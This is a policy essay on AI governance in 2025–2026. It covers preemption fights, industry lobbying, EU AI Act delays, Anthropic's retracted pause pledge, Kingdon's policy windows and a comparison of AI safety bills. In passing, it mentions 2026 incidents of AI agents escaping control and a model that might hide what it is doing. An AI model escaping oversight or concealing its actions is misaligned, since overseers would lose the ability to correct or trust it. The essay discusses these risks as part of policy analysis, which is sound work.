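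*Preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law, has caused a longer fight. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The administration tried again in December, when Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

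The House draft of June 2026 offered federal transparency and audit rules for the largest developers in exchange for its three-year block on state laws. Representative Erin Houchin said the draft would avoid a patchwork of fifty state laws that could leave America behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that states had protected the public while Congress stalled.

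Even when there is some agreement on what AI rules should contain, governance can stall over questions research can't settle, such as how much power states like California should have. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo saw support for disclosure and outside auditing from both large AI developers and safety advocates. Politicians were mainly fighting about whether a federal law should be a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. Researchers can describe the effects of each, and could usefully estimate how much differing state laws cost developers.

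Whether a federal bill overrides stricter state laws also affects who supports it. Companies have a strong reason to accept federal duties if they no longer have to follow those state laws, and much less reason otherwise. Representative Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, which made it more protective but gave the industry less in return.

### Money and delay

The AI industry can also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national AI policy with light rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Even if its target wins, such a campaign may deter other legislators from pursuing AI bills.

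The industry isn't united, though. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Politicians who sponsor AI laws can also still win elections. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November, according to Crowell & Moring.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. A European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The companies' request may not have been the only reason, since the Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive and the Trump administration had been attacking European technology rules.

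The official reasons for the delay were late standards and slow national authorities. A sceptic might suspect that these were an excuse, but the standards really were late, and without them companies would have had trouble proving that they complied. If engineers had finished the standards on time, companies would have had a much weaker argument for delay. Unfinished technical work was therefore part of the bottleneck in Europe, although more technical work would not have removed the political pressure or made slow governments set up their authorities.

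### Promises that nobody can enforce

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' dangers. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, politicians had become more hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest safety requirements without cooperation from the rest of the industry. Better tests would have solved only the first problem. They might also have made the promise harder to keep, since a clear result would have required Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued.

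A developer gives up little by promising to pause while the dangerous model is years away, and gives up much more once rivals are about to build it. California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but the law lets a developer revise its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the changes.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a White House accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It asks each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Researchers had recommended outside audits for years, so their work probably helped shape the accord. But although Trump called it "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that ignores it faces only embarrassment.

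Penalties can also be too small to deter large companies. The June draft would have fined developers up to $1 million per violation per day. For a single violation, the maximum fine would take most of the revenue of the smallest company covered, which brings in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. It would take less than 1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day. If breaking the rule gained the larger company a month's lead over its rivals, it might well decide to pay.

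A company that chooses to slow down gives the public much less assurance than one that has to, even though Anthropic still postponed a major training run later in the year it dropped its pledge. The best defence of voluntary promises is that legislators can turn them into law, as California did with safety frameworks.

### Policy windows

Governments sometimes act quickly after years of ignoring a problem. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon explained how this happens using three streams that develop mostly independently. In the *problem stream*, accidents, statistics and complaints make people notice that something is wrong. In the *policy stream*, specialists develop and discard possible solutions. The *politics stream* consists of elections, public opinion and pressure from interest groups.

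A *policy window* is a short period when the three come together and a major change becomes possible. A politician or campaigner then has to connect the problem to a solution before attention moves on. There is usually too little time to invent a solution, so politicians choose from those specialists have already prepared. Research can't open a window, but Kingdon's theory still offers a reply to the sceptic, because research largely determines which solutions are ready when one opens.

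Chatham House argues that international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone, and cites the Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crisis as examples. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and by September 26 governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines in January 1985 on what to report. Few governments were interested in making them binding until the disaster, but the earlier work made it possible to finish a treaty in five months. Chatham House similarly says that preparation before a crisis heavily affects the quality of the rules that follow.

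The theory is helpful for describing events but poor at predicting them, because people usually identify a window only after a law has passed. If no law passes, one person can say that the window never opened and another that campaigners wasted it.

### What followed the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face became public in July, and these events followed it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
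| July 23 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. |
| September 3 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence. |
| September 9 | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announce the Stop Rogue AI Act, on standards for the safe use of AI agents. |
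| September 13–14 | House Speaker Mike Johnson says AI legislation can't be rushed. Trump calls the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". |
| October 5 | The New York City Council holds a hearing on AI risk with witnesses from AI companies and people who recently left them. |
| October 16 | Politico publishes a draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress. |
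| November 3 | Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate. |

The attack clearly made politicians pay attention, but it didn't produce a federal law. A columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that people were treating the attack as a mistake to learn from without making any new rules. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors when it was introduced, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-November it had 11, in a House of 435 members.

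The elections may have mattered more. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and 56% of voters in an exit poll considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills and nearby construction. A new majority with that mandate could spend its time on data centres and never address catastrophic risk.

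Even politicians who agree that AI is urgent can delay a law by fighting over who should write it. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their authority. Any bill the new Congress passes will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

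### Where the new bills came from

Kingdon's theory predicts that the bills will contain mostly old ideas, and the FRONTIER Act fits that prediction. Its authors had released most of its contents in June, before the attack, and Hendrix cites lawyers who think the June draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's law in turn drew a good deal on the 2023 paper by Shevlane and his co-authors and on the state's expert report. The plan to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis came from an earlier House task force. Research therefore shaped the bill, but mostly through other documents that legislators could copy.

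Copying saves time but spreads choices that nobody has examined carefully. The June draft counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. California's law and Anthropic's draft use similar figures. No research seems to favour 50 people over 20 or 500, so legislators probably chose the number because another law already had it.

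A few ideas were newer and responded more directly to events in 2026. Trahan's revised version included audits of automated AI research, and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. Researchers had discussed both subjects for years, but many earlier laws focused on safety plans and tests before release.

### Anthropic's draft

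Anthropic published its own proposals in June and later turned them into a draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. It differs in several important ways from the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
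|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks and proves its case |
| Who may evaluate developers? | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Can officials update the standards? | Yes, through regulations | Hardly at all |
| What happens to state laws? | It overrides laws on the most advanced models, such as SB 53 | It does the same, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

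The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above the damage threshold. Baker Botts notes that no publicly disclosed incident has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the department would therefore have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim fears the bill could close the policy window by giving politicians a weak law to pass, after which they might feel they had dealt with the problem. Still, he prefers its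 provisions on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, was more generous, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that Bullock also saw a respectable reason for limiting the government's powers, which is that emergency orders and flexible regulations are the easiest powers for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had already faced this problem, since the Pentagon had banned it in February and the government had made it suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June.

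Thezvi thinks the company was simply protecting itself and trying to override the state laws while Republicans still controlled Congress. Either way, the two bills differ mainly over how much to trust the government. Research can narrow that dispute a little. For example, an emergency order could take effect at once but lapse unless a judge confirmed it within ten days. That would let officials act quickly while making it harder for them to punish a company for months.

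Anthropic soon retreated on one point, telling lawmakers that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Critics were able to explain the draft's problems within days because they had already spent months studying similar bills. This is a modest example of research expertise affecting a bill's text after a policy window opens.

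Drafting a bill early saves time, but it may also limit what people ask for. The FRONTIER Act, for example, was written as a compromise when fewer politicians cared about AI safety. By October, Bullock thought the politics had changed enough that new bills should go further. Researchers could reduce this problem by drafting a stricter version at the same time and explaining what evidence would justify it.

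### If no warning comes first

A government that relies on shocks is assuming that a disaster people can recover from will come before one they can't. Suppose that recoverable disasters happen at a rate of a per year and irreversible ones at a rate of b, and that a share q of the recoverable ones lead to effective rules. If the events are independent, the chance that a useful warning comes first is

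aq / (aq + b).

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 9% and b is 1%. If every warning leads to action, a useful warning comes first 90% of the time. The figure falls to 82% if only half of warnings lead to action, and to 50% if one in nine does. The response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that q, the share of warnings that lead to action, may be well below 1.

Having a bill ready helps only after a warning. If governments always acted but took four years to build a regime, the chance of an irreversible disaster in the meantime would be about 4%. Cutting the delay to one year would reduce that to about 1%, but it would not help in the 10% of cases in which no warning comes first.

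The real rates of warning are unknown and probably differ between dangers. The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can escape control without causing a catastrophe, so loss of control may well produce more warnings. A model that successfully hides what it is doing might produce none, and an engineered pathogen could kill millions the first time somebody released it.

Governments can sometimes act without a disaster. The EU passed the AI Act and California passed SB 53 before the attack on Hugging Face. But California's law is fairly light, and the EU has already postponed some of its stricter rules. To have stricter rules ready for a danger that comes without warning, a government would have to persuade people to accept burdens now because of an event they have never seen. Good research is necessary for that but may not be enough.

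### Where research was the bottleneck

A useful test is whether finished research of high quality would probably have changed the result.

| Case | What was missing | Would better research have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control in 1946 | Trust between the United States and the Soviet Union | Probably not |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed incidents and procedures | Yes, it could make the channel much more useful |
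| Biden's executive order | The next president's support | No |
| Preemption | Agreement on what states may do | A little |
| The EU's high-risk rules | Standards, national authorities and political support | Yes, in part |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Clear tests and a way to bind rivals | In part |
| White House accord | Legal force | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Votes and time in Congress | Hardly for passing it, but probably for carrying it out |

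The sceptic is right that politics was the main obstacle in most of these cases, at least five of the eight. But the eight are mainly cases where governance stalled, broke down or lacked force, so they can't show how often research is the bottleneck in general. They do suggest that the earlier illustrative figure of 30% for how often research finishes last was not absurdly low.

Some kinds of research were needed more than others, contrary to the sceptic's view. The missing work was mostly practical, such as test standards, definitions of reportable incidents and ways to check what a rival is doing. Some of it becomes urgent only after politicians have agreed. For example, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, officials will have only six months to write its regulations, and they will need people who already know how to do it. Another general paper arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous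 would probably not have changed any of the eight results.
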